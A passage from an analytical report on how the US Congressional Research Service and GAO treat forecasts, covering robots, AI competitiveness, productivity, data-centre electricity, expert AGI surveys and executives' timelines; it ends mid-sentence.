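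GAO organizes each topic with a checklist called STEER (social, technological, environmental, economic and regulatory). For gene editing, the social heading covers unequal access to treatment, the economic heading covers insurance, and the regulatory heading covers rules on editing embryos. The checklist helps GAO consider more than the technology itself, but it has no step for estimating when something will happen or how likely it is.

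GAO describes three possible futures for gene editing over the next ten years, with limited, some or wide availability. In the limited case, treatments remain expensive and cover few diseases. In the wide case, insurers find that a one-time cure is cheaper than years of drugs. GAO doesn't say which future is most likely. This fits the definition of foresight in EPTA's *Science and Technology Trends (2025)*, a project description for the second edition, as a way to identify "possible" paths. The three futures are still useful without probabilities because they show members of Congress how wide the range is and what would lead to each outcome.

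The first edition also treats an outside forecast more openly than the agents Spotlight does. Its chapter on plastics gives a figure of 2.18 million tons for bioplastic production in 2023 and an expected capacity of 4.6 million tons of biodegradable bioplastic in 2028. GAO attributes the production figure to an association "affiliated with the bioplastics industry" and provides an endnote. The comparison is flawed because the first figure is for production of all bioplastics and the second is for capacity to make only the biodegradable kind. But readers can at least see that the numbers come from a source with an interest in the industry, and they can look them up.

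### When general purpose robots might mature

The second edition of GAO's *On the Horizon* (GAO-26-108079), published on April 2, 2026, covers brain implants that enhance human abilities, general purpose robots, and the removal of debris from orbit. GAO interviewed eleven experts for this edition. At least five specialized in orbital debris, which leaves at most six for robots and implants combined. GAO says it consulted internal specialists to identify trends, and it no longer mentions the outside fellows.

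GAO gives no date for when general purpose robots will mature. On its web page for the report, GAO describes all three technologies as "trending toward maturity" and "approximately 10 years on the horizon," which suggests about 2036. But in the foreword, GAO says only that the series covers technologies that "may develop significantly" over ten years, which robots could do and still not be useful in most homes.

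GAO's closest statement to a forecast is conditional. "If the field continues on its current trajectory," GAO writes, these robots will be able to adapt to tasks they weren't programmed for, in places less controlled than a factory or laboratory. GAO doesn't measure that trajectory. It could have reported, for example, how many household tasks a robot could do in 2020 and in 2025, which would have given readers a trend to extrapolate.

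GAO explains why progress in robotics has sped up. Older robots ran on separate pieces of software for seeing, planning and moving, each written for a specific task. Developers can now replace the seeing and planning software with general AI models. If this kind of robot is asked to fetch a coffee, it uses one model to recognize the cup and another to plan the steps. But the planning model may not detect that the cup is slipping. Passing information between the models also takes time, so someone may have moved the cup before the robot reaches for it.

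Researchers have responded by training a single model that takes in images and instructions and directly outputs a robot's movements. The model can adjust the robot's reach as the cup moves. GAO reports that robots using recent models of this kind have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms with unfamiliar layouts.

GAO is just as specific about the obstacles. Force sensors for joints and pressure sensors for hands are still expensive or largely ineffective at some useful tasks. A robot that loses power while holding something heavy could injure or kill people nearby, and robotics researchers told GAO that their field was paying more attention to performance than to this danger. These details are more informative than "trending toward maturity," and a committee could follow progress on each. GAO doesn't say which obstacles will take longest to overcome.

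The chapter's outlook for robots also depends on a forecast that GAO hasn't made. If AI models are driving the shift to general purpose robots, then its timing and dangers depend a good deal on how fast those models improve. GAO says robots that use the models inherit their problems, including the difficulty of aligning them with human values, and could become especially dangerous through "loss of control of the underlying AI." It doesn't estimate how likely this is.

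GAO is much more precise about orbital debris. In its scenario, spacefaring countries remove five to ten large objects a year, which keeps the mass of debris between 400 and 800 kilometers up at about its 2025 level. GAO adds that technologies for small or tumbling debris "may not mature in the next 10 years." The scenario isn't a prediction, but readers could still compare it with the facts in 2036. In GAO's scenario for robots, they inspect pipes, repair power grids and clear rubble after disasters, but GAO doesn't say how many there are, what they cost or how often they need human help.

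Debris is easier to be specific about in some ways, because people can count objects in orbit and GAO could draw on published studies of how many need to come down. But GAO could have been more specific about robots without claiming to know the future. One scenario might have robots doing a tenth of pipe inspections in large cities by 2036, with a person approving every repair. Another might have them still confined to trials. GAO used a range of scenarios like this for gene editing in 2024, but in 2026 it gave each technology only one.

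### Measuring the AI race

In May 2026, GAO published a framework for comparing the United States with other countries in AI (GAO-26-107624). Judging by GAO's summary, the framework measures present capability and progress so far, and has no separate step for expected capability. It measures the capability of countries rather than of AI systems, since GAO defines competitiveness as how well a nation "develops or deploys AI technologies compared to other nations."

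The framework groups factors under science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. An analyst first chooses an outcome to assess, then picks indicators, analyzes the data and develops policy options. For example, if lawmakers wanted to help US companies export AI, an analyst could rank the United States and its peers on progress toward influencing global technology standards. GAO's summary describes the method but doesn't rank any countries.

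Making the analyst choose an outcome improves on CRS's 2025 paper about DeepSeek, which discussed an AI race without saying what the winner would get. Because analysts choose the outcome, one studying exports and another studying military uses could disagree about who is ahead and both be right.

Some of the factors are useful for looking ahead, since countries that are training more researchers and building more data centers now will probably have more capable AI in a few years. An analyst could also choose a forecast as one of the indicators. But the policy options from the last step may take years to work, and a ranking based on 2026 data could be out of date by then. If a committee wanted to know whether the United States would still be ahead in 2030, the analyst would have to get an estimate of future AI capabilities elsewhere.

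## What do they do with projections about jobs, growth and electricity?

CRS and GAO readily cite numerical forecasts about the economy and the power grid. CRS has cited estimates of how much AI will raise productivity, how many businesses will use it and how much electricity data centers will need by 2030. GAO has repeated an electricity forecast for 2026 that readers can now check. So a general aversion to forecasts doesn't explain why the agencies give no dates for AI capability. Many of the economic forecasts also depend on what AI will be able to do, though CRS rarely points this out.

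### Estimates of growth

The Congressional Research Service's *The Macroeconomic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) (IF12762), by Lida Weinstock and Paul Tierno, came out in January 2025, and an April update left its estimates unchanged. Three of them show how wide the range is:

- Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, would rise 15% if generative AI automated 25% of all work tasks.
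- Total factor productivity would rise about 0.53% over ten years. This is the part of output that extra labor and capital don't explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technological progress.
- Gross domestic product (GDP) could rise to about 35% above its baseline in the long run.

Weinstock and Tierno attribute the first estimate to Goldman Sachs and each of the others to "one study." Readers have to follow the links to learn that the 0.53% comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, and the 35% from a Bank for International Settlements working paper.

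The three numbers measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A company that buys more machines can raise its labor productivity without raising total factor productivity. Weinstock and Tierno also give no period for the 15% or the 35%. But Acemoglu's figure works out to about 0.05% a year, too small to notice in the annual statistics, while a 15% gain would be very large even if it took a decade or two.

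Weinstock and Tierno write that estimates of the effect on GDP "vary but are typically positive." They ask good questions about the long run, such as how many new tasks AI will create and whether adoption will be even across industries. They add that the 35% gain "could be much smaller depending on the scenario," including which industries adopt AI and whether people expect the productivity gains. They don't explain why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower than Goldman's.

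Economists' projections depend partly on what they expect AI to do. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, Wells (2026) reports that Acemoglu considered the kinds of tasks that current models are intended for and found it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains." Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, told Wells that AI was creating the potential for "massive productivity gains." An estimate based on current models could be right about those models and still be far too low for models released in five years.

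CRS identifies one way AI could have a much larger effect. Weinstock and Tierno write that if AI sped up research and development, it would raise the rate of long-run growth and not just the level of output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain the difference with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one. An invention that helps researchers make further inventions can raise growth for much longer. Whether AI can do research is a question about capability, and IF12762 does not estimate when or how well it might.

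### Changing the assumption about AI

The Goldman estimate is the easiest to experiment with because CRS states its main assumption, that AI automates 25% of tasks. The calculation below is a simple illustration, not Goldman's own model.

Suppose a company's work takes 100 hours and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 25 of them. If productivity rises 15%, the same work takes about 87 hours, so AI has saved about 13 of the 25 hours. The other 12 might go to checking and correcting the AI's output. More capable AI could save more time by taking over more tasks, needing less supervision, or both.

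| Share of tasks AI takes over | Productivity gain if it saves about half the time | Productivity gain if it saves all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 11% |
| 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 50% | 35% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% | 400% |

Doubling the share of tasks from 25% to 50% more than doubles the gain, from 15% to 35%. If AI could do 80% of the work without supervision, each remaining hour of human work would produce five times as much.

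The bottom right number is based on the assumptions that customers want five times as much output, that workers can move freely to the tasks AI can't do, and that employers adopt AI wherever it works. It is not a prediction, and the actual gain would probably be much smaller and take years to arrive. But a member of Congress shouldn't rely on the 15% figure if they expect AI to do most office work by 2035, or if they expect it to stay roughly as it was in 2025.

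### Adoption and investment

Weinstock and Tierno also cite forecasts of how quickly businesses will adopt AI. In a February 2024 Census Bureau survey, 5.4% of businesses used AI, and businesses expected the share to reach 6.6% by that fall. CRS published the paper after fall 2024, so they could probably have reported the actual figure instead.

For the longer term, they write that AI seems to be spreading about as slowly as personal computers or cloud computing did, and that workplace use could take over a decade to reach roughly 40% or more. They base the comparison on work by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. But Wells notes that the same bank found that 55% of people in the United States reported using AI as of August 2025, and that AI was spreading faster than computers or the internet had at comparable stages.

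The 55% includes use outside work, so it doesn't prove CRS wrong. Wells also cites a Stanford figure that 78% of businesses used AI in 2024, while the Census Bureau found 5.4% that year. The two surveys must be measuring very different things. A forecast that "40%" of workplaces will use AI means little unless the forecaster says what counts as use.

IF12762 includes a forecast that private US investment in AI would grow from $47.4 billion in 2022 to $81.7 billion in 2025, which looks badly out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (IF13301, 2026), by Eva Su, estimates that major US technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The two figures cover different kinds of spending, but that seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

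Su cites two longer forecasts from investment firms that she doesn't name. One is for about $7.5 trillion of additional spending worldwide from 2026 through 2030, an average of $1.5 trillion a year. The other is for about $7.6 trillion in total from 2026 through 2031, an average of less than $1.3 trillion a year. The first is higher per year even though it counts only additional spending.

Su doesn't take a side on returns. She writes that some people in the industry expect AI to produce material abundance, while critics think such expectations may be overstated. She compares the boom with British railways in the 1840s and the internet companies of the late 1990s, when investors put too much money into technologies that did change the economy. She also warns that stock prices could fall either because AI disappoints investors or because it works so well that it takes revenue from existing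 companies, as she says AI coding tools had already done to some software firms in 2026.

Su's paper comes closer than IF12762 to considering AI that replaces workers on a large scale. In that scenario, people who lost their jobs would spend less and default on more loans, which could spread the damage to banks. Su adds that as of July 2026 "AI had not reached its projected long-term capacity" and that there was no evidence of widespread labor market disruption. She doesn't explain what that capacity is or who projected it, though the scenario depends on it.

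By November 2026, the Congressional Research Service index also listed *AI Investment and the U.S. Economy* (IF13346), by Weinstock and others, and *The Role of Circular Finance in Funding AI Investment* (IF13349), by Tierno. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns that such loops can make demand look stronger than it is. They also make returns harder to predict, because rising chip sales may not mean that the developer's customers find AI more useful.

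### Jobs

The Congressional Research Service's main paper on AI and jobs, Elizabeth Weber Handwerker's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (IF13182, March 10, 2026), describes several frameworks that economists use to think about new technology. It contains no projections and does not estimate how many jobs AI will eliminate or create.

Handwerker's central idea is that technology usually replaces tasks rather than whole jobs. When US banks installed automated teller machines in the 1970s and 1980s, tellers spent less time handing out cash and more time explaining financial services, and the total number of tellers grew. She adds that teller employment has declined more recently as banking moved online.

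She also discusses how long such changes take. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to build new factories around them. AI could spread faster, since many people already do their work on computers. In the long run, earlier technologies created more well-paying jobs than they destroyed. But the new jobs often went to different people, and many who lost their jobs suffered lasting harm to their incomes and even their health.

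Some of the frameworks are specific to generative AI. It learns from examples, so it can do tasks that nobody knows how to explain step by step, such as writing prose. It can pass the habits of a company's best workers on to beginners. But it can do hard tasks with apparent ease and then fail at simple ones, which Handwerker calls "jagged intelligence." Her example is a model that recommends walking to a car wash to wash a car. She writes that this unevenness may make AI less able to fully replace people.

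These frameworks work best if people remain better than machines at something employers will pay for. Bank tellers could move to explaining financial services because cash machines couldn't do that work, but chatbots can. If AI could do most of the new tasks as well as the old ones, the history of bank tellers would be a poor guide. Handwerker doesn't consider this case. She worries that a shortage of entry-level jobs would leave too few people to become the experienced workers "still needed in a world with greater GenAI adoption," which assumes employers will still need them.

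Jagged intelligence describes particular models, and a later model may not make the same mistakes. Handwerker recognizes that AI can already do some work that used to require a lot of education, and ends by saying that nobody knows which kinds of education are safe from it. That uncertainty would have been much greater if she had asked what happens when the models improve.

Handwerker had taken a more concrete approach a year earlier in the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) (IN12537, March 27). She summarized three studies in which companies gave an AI tool to some workers before others, so that researchers could compare the two groups:

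- Software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer who had access to a coding assistant completed more tasks. At Microsoft, recent hires gained the most.
- Customer support agents with two months of experience and an AI assistant handled calls as well as agents with six months of experience and no assistant.
- Materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more new materials, and the scientists who were already best at choosing which ideas to test gained the most.

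Within weeks, on May 16, 2025, the economics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that nobody should rely on the third study's findings. The Congressional Research Service removed the study from its Insight the same day and added a note explaining why.

However, CRS didn't fully adjust the conclusion. In March, Handwerker wrote that beginners gained most in two studies and the strongest workers in the third, and that this showed "how much is still unknown about which workers will be most affected." The May version kept nearly the same sentence, even though the two remaining studies agreed that beginners gained more. The conclusion was still reasonable, because two studies are not many.

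The case studies are useful evidence about the tools companies had, but weak evidence about future jobs. The customer support assistant used GPT-3 technology in 2020 and 2021, and the developers got their assistant in 2022 and 2023. Both tools made suggestions that a person could accept or ignore. A tool like that can make a new employee better at the job, but a company with an agent that handles the whole call might not hire that employee at all. Neither version of IN12537 considers AI that could do most of a person's work.

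### An electricity forecast that came due

In its April 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects (GAO-25-107172), GAO reported, citing the International Energy Agency, that data centers used about 4% of US electricity in 2022 and could use 6% in 2026. Both figures most likely come from the agency's *Electricity 2024* report, published in January 2024, so the forecast was already more than a year old. GAO handled this forecast much better than the one about AI agents that it published five months later, because it named the source and gave the 2022 figure as a starting point.

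The newest official estimate is in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with support from the Department of Energy. The report estimates that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the US total. In its main scenario, their use grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching about 302 TWh. That would be roughly 7% of US electricity use, depending on how much other use grows.

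The 6% forecast was therefore a little low but reasonably close. The comparison isn't exact, because the Berkeley figure leaves out cryptocurrency and is partly a projection. The researchers' main data on equipment shipments ended in the third quarter of 2025.

Even estimates for past years change. The estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of the range the laboratory projected in December 2024. Smith and colleagues attribute the change mainly to lower reported shipments of AI chips and new assumptions about how much power AI servers use when they answer users' requests.

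### Ranges for 2028 and 2030

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) gives its readers more than one forecast of data center electricity use. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (R48646, version 8, May 2026) put that use at 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the US total, and reported that it "could double or triple by 2028." Another CRS report, *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (R48762), gives the 2028 range as 325 to 580 TWh, which is 1.8 to 3.3 times the 2023 level.

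R48646 also pairs a chip company's claim about its own products with an outside estimate. Nvidia reported a 4,000-fold improvement over ten years in how much computing its AI chips do per watt. CRS attributes this figure to Nvidia and prints it next to the International Energy Agency's "more conservative" estimate, an improvement of 100-fold or greater between 2008 and 2023.

A newer report, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026; R49326), cites the June estimate and another from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organization.

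| Forecast | Year | Data center use | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley laboratory, December 2024 | 2028 | 325 to 580 TWh | 6.7% to 12.0% |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | 2030 | 521 to 843 TWh | 9.5% to 15.3% |
| Electric Power Research Institute, February 2026 | 2030 | 380 to 790 TWh | 9% to 17% |

At the low end, the Berkeley forecast for 2030 is over a third higher than the institute's in terawatt-hours, although the two are close as shares of total US electricity use, at 9% and 9.5%. The shares are close because Smith and colleagues use a forecast in which total use reaches about 5,500 TWh, while the institute's numbers imply a total of only 4,200 to 4,600 TWh. Lawson and colleagues don't mention this difference, and the similar percentages could easily mislead someone planning power plants.

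Otherwise they explain the disagreement well. They say projections are uncertain "in large part due to uncertainty about future technology changes," including how widely people will adopt AI. They also cite a study that found a bias toward overestimating demand, and disclose that it was prepared for an environmental advocacy group. An investment bank's analysis found that only about 50% to 60% of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time.

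Smith and colleagues show how much individual assumptions matter. Their main scenario has electricity use at 649 TWh in 2030. If AI chips last an average of four years instead of five, the figure falls to 590 TWh. If the servers that run AI models for users are busier and use more power while idle, it rises to 782 TWh.

None of these scenarios directly changes what AI can do. The model starts from expected purchases of servers and chips, and Smith and colleagues say they don't include major departures from current trends, such as technological breakthroughs. Capability affects the projections through those purchases, because companies will order more chips if they expect AI to do more valuable work. A breakthrough could raise electricity use by making AI more useful, or lower it by letting developers get the same results with fewer chips.

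CRS and GAO print ranges for electricity but not for AI capability, and bad data alone can't explain the difference, because the data on electricity are also poor. GAO called estimates of generative AI's effects "highly variable because of a lack of available data." The Energy Information Administration got nine usable responses when it tried to survey 50 data centers for a pilot study. It agreed to end a later survey of cryptocurrency mining after a trade association and a mining company sued.

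Two other differences probably matter more. Everyone agrees on what a terawatt-hour is, but not on what AGI is. And Congress ordered the Department of Energy to study data centers' electricity use in the Energy Act of 2020, so CRS has an official range to quote. The closest equivalent for AI capability is the Pentagon's AGI study, which Congress didn't order until 2025.

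## Do they cite expert surveys or company leaders' predictions?

CRS and GAO hardly ever cite either. Sixteen of their products since 2023 deal closely enough with AI capability to be worth counting. None of them gives a date for AGI, reports the results of an expert survey on when AI will reach some level of ability, or repeats an executive's timeline. The sixteen are:

- CRS's seven products on generative AI, AI in general, regulation, DeepSeek, agents, biosecurity and Executive Order 14409
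- two CRS papers on military technology, in their 2024 versions
- two CRS papers on the government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic
- GAO's Spotlights on generative AI, malicious use and agents
- GAO's two question-and-answer reports from 2024

Two of the products come close to citing an expert survey or a company leader's prediction. The longer military paper cites Bostrom's 2014 book in a footnote, and GAO's Spotlight on AI agents repeats an unnamed organization's forecast for 2028, though that forecast is about decisions at work, not AGI. Another product may well cite a survey, since the Congressional Research Service index alone has 75 entries.

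### What AI researchers expected

CRS and GAO could have cited an expert survey in their work on generative AI as early as June 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey of machine learning researchers from late 2019. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do all or almost all tasks that people can do now.

A forecasting tournament had also taken place by the time CRS published its general report on AI that August. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, describes how 169 people spent four months in 2022 forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade each other. They were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters," people with excellent records at predicting world events.

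The largest survey of researchers came a little later. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. AI Impacts asked the researchers, among other things, when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Their combined forecast, which assumed that science continued without major disruption, was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

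A smaller survey in 2022 had put the 50% date at 2060. The date moved 13 years in little more than a year, after moving one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Researchers may have learned something important about AI from it, or their answers may simply reflect recent news.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers about occupations instead of tasks, and as a group they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2116. The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations makes little sense if a job is a collection of tasks, because machines that beat people at every task could do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but it may have mattered that the second group first had to think about particular occupations, including surgeons and truck drivers,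 and name one that machines would take over last.

A subtler change of wording also made a large difference. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of the event within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. On the question about tasks, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years for the first group and after 34 years for the second.

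The 2047 date combines the two. An analyst could therefore take 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey without misquoting it. Reporting only one would give Congress a false idea of how settled the researchers' views were, but leaving out all four hides that many researchers thought it could happen within a few decades.

### The 2026 panel

A newer source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May of that year. The institute defined AGI much more carefully than CRS has. To qualify, a system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as human labor, and outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks.

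The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80% and expected it in 2047.

A summary can easily drop the words "if it did". An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' median date for a 75% chance, on the same condition, was 2065, which works out to 60% overall. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" would clearly be too strong.

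The institute also asked whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than asking directly whether it would exist. Such a question can be settled clearly, but it is easy to misreport. Critics found such a mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel. The institute had asked how panelists would judge AI progress in 2030, then presented the answers as the probability of each outcome. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text.

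An analyst who wanted to avoid AGI could use another result from the 2026 survey. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity did, including an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The scale is subjective, but a member of Congress doesn't need a definition of AGI to understand it.

### Company leaders' dates

Company executives had also given Congress and the public forecasts with timeframes. On July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could already help with some steps in making biological weapons, though unreliably. He saw "a substantial risk", extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces."

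CRS published its general report on AI ten days later. In it, Harris quoted Jason Matheny's March warning about AI and biological weapons, but not Amodei's forecast. Amodei's would have been more useful to a committee because he said roughly when the danger might arrive and on what basis, while Matheny gave no date.

Two essays from the fall of 2024 made bigger claims. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days." Counting from then, two thousand days ends in early 2030 and four thousand in late 2035. In October, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI," smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, "could come as early as 2026," but added that it might take much longer.

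Both essays hedge with words like "possible" and "could," as CRS and GAO papers do, so neither made a prediction that anyone could easily prove wrong. But the dates are still evidence of what the people deciding how much to spend on AI thought was plausible.

| Product | Date | Forecasts already public |
|---|---|---|
| CRS's first generative AI overview and GAO's first Spotlight | June 2023 | *Forecasting AI Progress*: 50% by 2060 |
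| CRS's general report on AI | August 2023 | The tournament described by Hadshar; Amodei's two to three years for biological weapons |
| CRS's longer military paper | February 2024 | Grace and colleagues: 50% by 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all jobs |
| GAO's second question-and-answer report | October 2024 | Altman's "few thousand days"; Amodei's "as early as 2026" |
| CRS's papers on Executive Order 14409 and biosecurity | July 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute: medians of 2050 and 2047, if AGI arrives this century |

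### How company claims reach Congress

CRS and GAO don't cite executives' timelines, but they rely heavily on AI companies for information about what AI can do now. The two agencies differ in how they handle the companies' claims.

GAO attributes statements to developers and says what it didn't check, as it did in its 2024 reports.

CRS usually signals that a claim isn't its own by writing that companies "claimed," "stated" or "asserted" something, or that it "reportedly" happened. This wording attributes the claim but doesn't show whether CRS found no evidence, found conflicting evidence or didn't look for any.

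The Congressional Research Service (CRS) sometimes doesn't identify whose views it is reporting. *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* cites "some stakeholders" who argue that competition is thriving in each part of generative AI development. A stakeholder could be a professor or a company under antitrust investigation. In a summary on AI regulation, CRS also writes that "proponents" and "opponents" of broad rules each "assert" their case. This makes a paper look balanced, but readers can't discount a claim made by someone with money at stake if they don't know who made it.

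### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Amodei's views matter most directly in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026; IN12669, version of April 21). The Pentagon had reportedly asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further involvement by a human operator. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

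Sayler, who wrote the Insight, quotes Amodei's explanation that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but that current frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. She cites no error rates, trials or outside experts to test this claim, and she doesn't say whether the Pentagon disagreed about reliability or only about who should decide.

According to the statement, the weapons may prove critical but AI isn't reliable enough "today." Sayler doesn't ask when it will be. Yet she ends by saying that Congress may restrict funds if it considers the risk unacceptable "at the current stage of technological development," and she mentions a law requiring annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029. AI will probably be much more reliable by then, so a restriction based on its present weaknesses could soon lose its justification.

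Amodei's claim deserves more trust than a typical executive statement because he was telling a large customer that his product wasn't good enough for something the customer wanted to do. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. But the refusal may also have helped the company's reputation. The day after Trump's order, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026; IF13217, version of October 14).

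Harris and her coauthors devote most of that In Focus to revenue, lawsuits and competition. They repeat Anthropic's view that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and describe it as part of "a broader debate" about what frontier models can do. Their outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found "vulnerabilities in every system" it tested. That finding is about safeguards against misuse. A model could have excellent safeguards and still mistake a bus for a tank, so the finding does little to test Anthropic's claim.

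Harris and her coauthors are even briefer about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to only about 50 partners in April 2026. "Per Anthropic," the company limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They don't say what the model had done or whether anyone outside the company had confirmed it. This gap is important because the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two later Anthropic models in June, and readers would want to know whether the danger justified that.

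The In Focus doesn't name Amodei or mention his September 12 essay calling for slower development of frontier models, although CRS updated the paper a month after the essay. It does discuss whether government action might hurt Anthropic's ability to innovate. None of the five questions it suggests to Congress is about what future models will be able to do.

### A slowdown and antitrust law

CRS did discuss the essay in a Legal Sidebar, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Collaboration and Antitrust Law* (LSB11485), by the attorney Jay Sykes. Targeted News Service carried the Sidebar's opening on September 29, 2026. Sykes begins with an executive's view, reporting that Amodei had argued for slowing the pace of frontier development to reduce catastrophic risks.

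The legal problem is that competitors who agree to slow down may be agreeing to offer customers less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a lawsuit that makes roughly that accusation. The question had also come up earlier in the summer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an Anthropic essay on AI that could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic said that AI hadn't reached that point but was speeding up AI development at an alarming rate.

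A capability forecast might not help a court much here. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was reasonable because it protected public safety. Judges could likewise decide that companies are not allowed to suppress competition even if the danger is real.

Congress is in a different position because it can change the law. If models able to build their successors are a year away, an exemption for safety agreements might be urgent. If they are 20 years away, Congress could wait for better evidence and avoid giving four powerful companies an excuse to cooperate. Members need some view about timing to make a sensible choice, and Amodei's essay alone is a poor basis for one.

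### Are there good reasons to leave forecasts out?

Executives' financial interests are the most obvious reason for caution about their predictions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing," or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competitors.

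These are good reasons not to rely on an executive's word alone, but they don't show that the predictions are wrong. If both promises and warnings count as marketing, anything a company leader says about the future can be dismissed. CRS took a better approach in its work on data centers, where it printed Nvidia's claim about chip efficiency next to a much lower outside estimate. It could also print Amodei's 2026 date next to the researchers' 2047.

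The problem with the surveys, by contrast, is that experts haven't been very good at predicting AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025.

More recent forecasts have had similar trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could finish, with 80% reliability, software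 tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

All three forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, or looked likely to. But experts do not always underestimate it. Grace and colleagues found that respondents to later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that researchers had also forecast in 2016.

Short-term forecasting skill doesn't settle the argument about AGI either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to AI that can do most jobs.

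Individual forecasters also change their minds. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the widely read *AI 2027* scenario, moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A CRS paper that cited either forecast could have been out of date within months, and CRS doesn't always update its papers that quickly.

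These are strong arguments against presenting any one date as certain, but much weaker arguments for leaving dates out, because knowing about the disagreement and the errors is useful to Congress. A member who read all sixteen products would learn that AI is changing quickly. They wouldn't learn that researchers had given a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, that another version of the question produced a date 69 years later, or that some company leaders were talking about the next ten years.

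CRS used to give Congress a rough timeline for general AI, attributed to "most analysts," and then dropped it in 2023. It could have replaced it with something like this:

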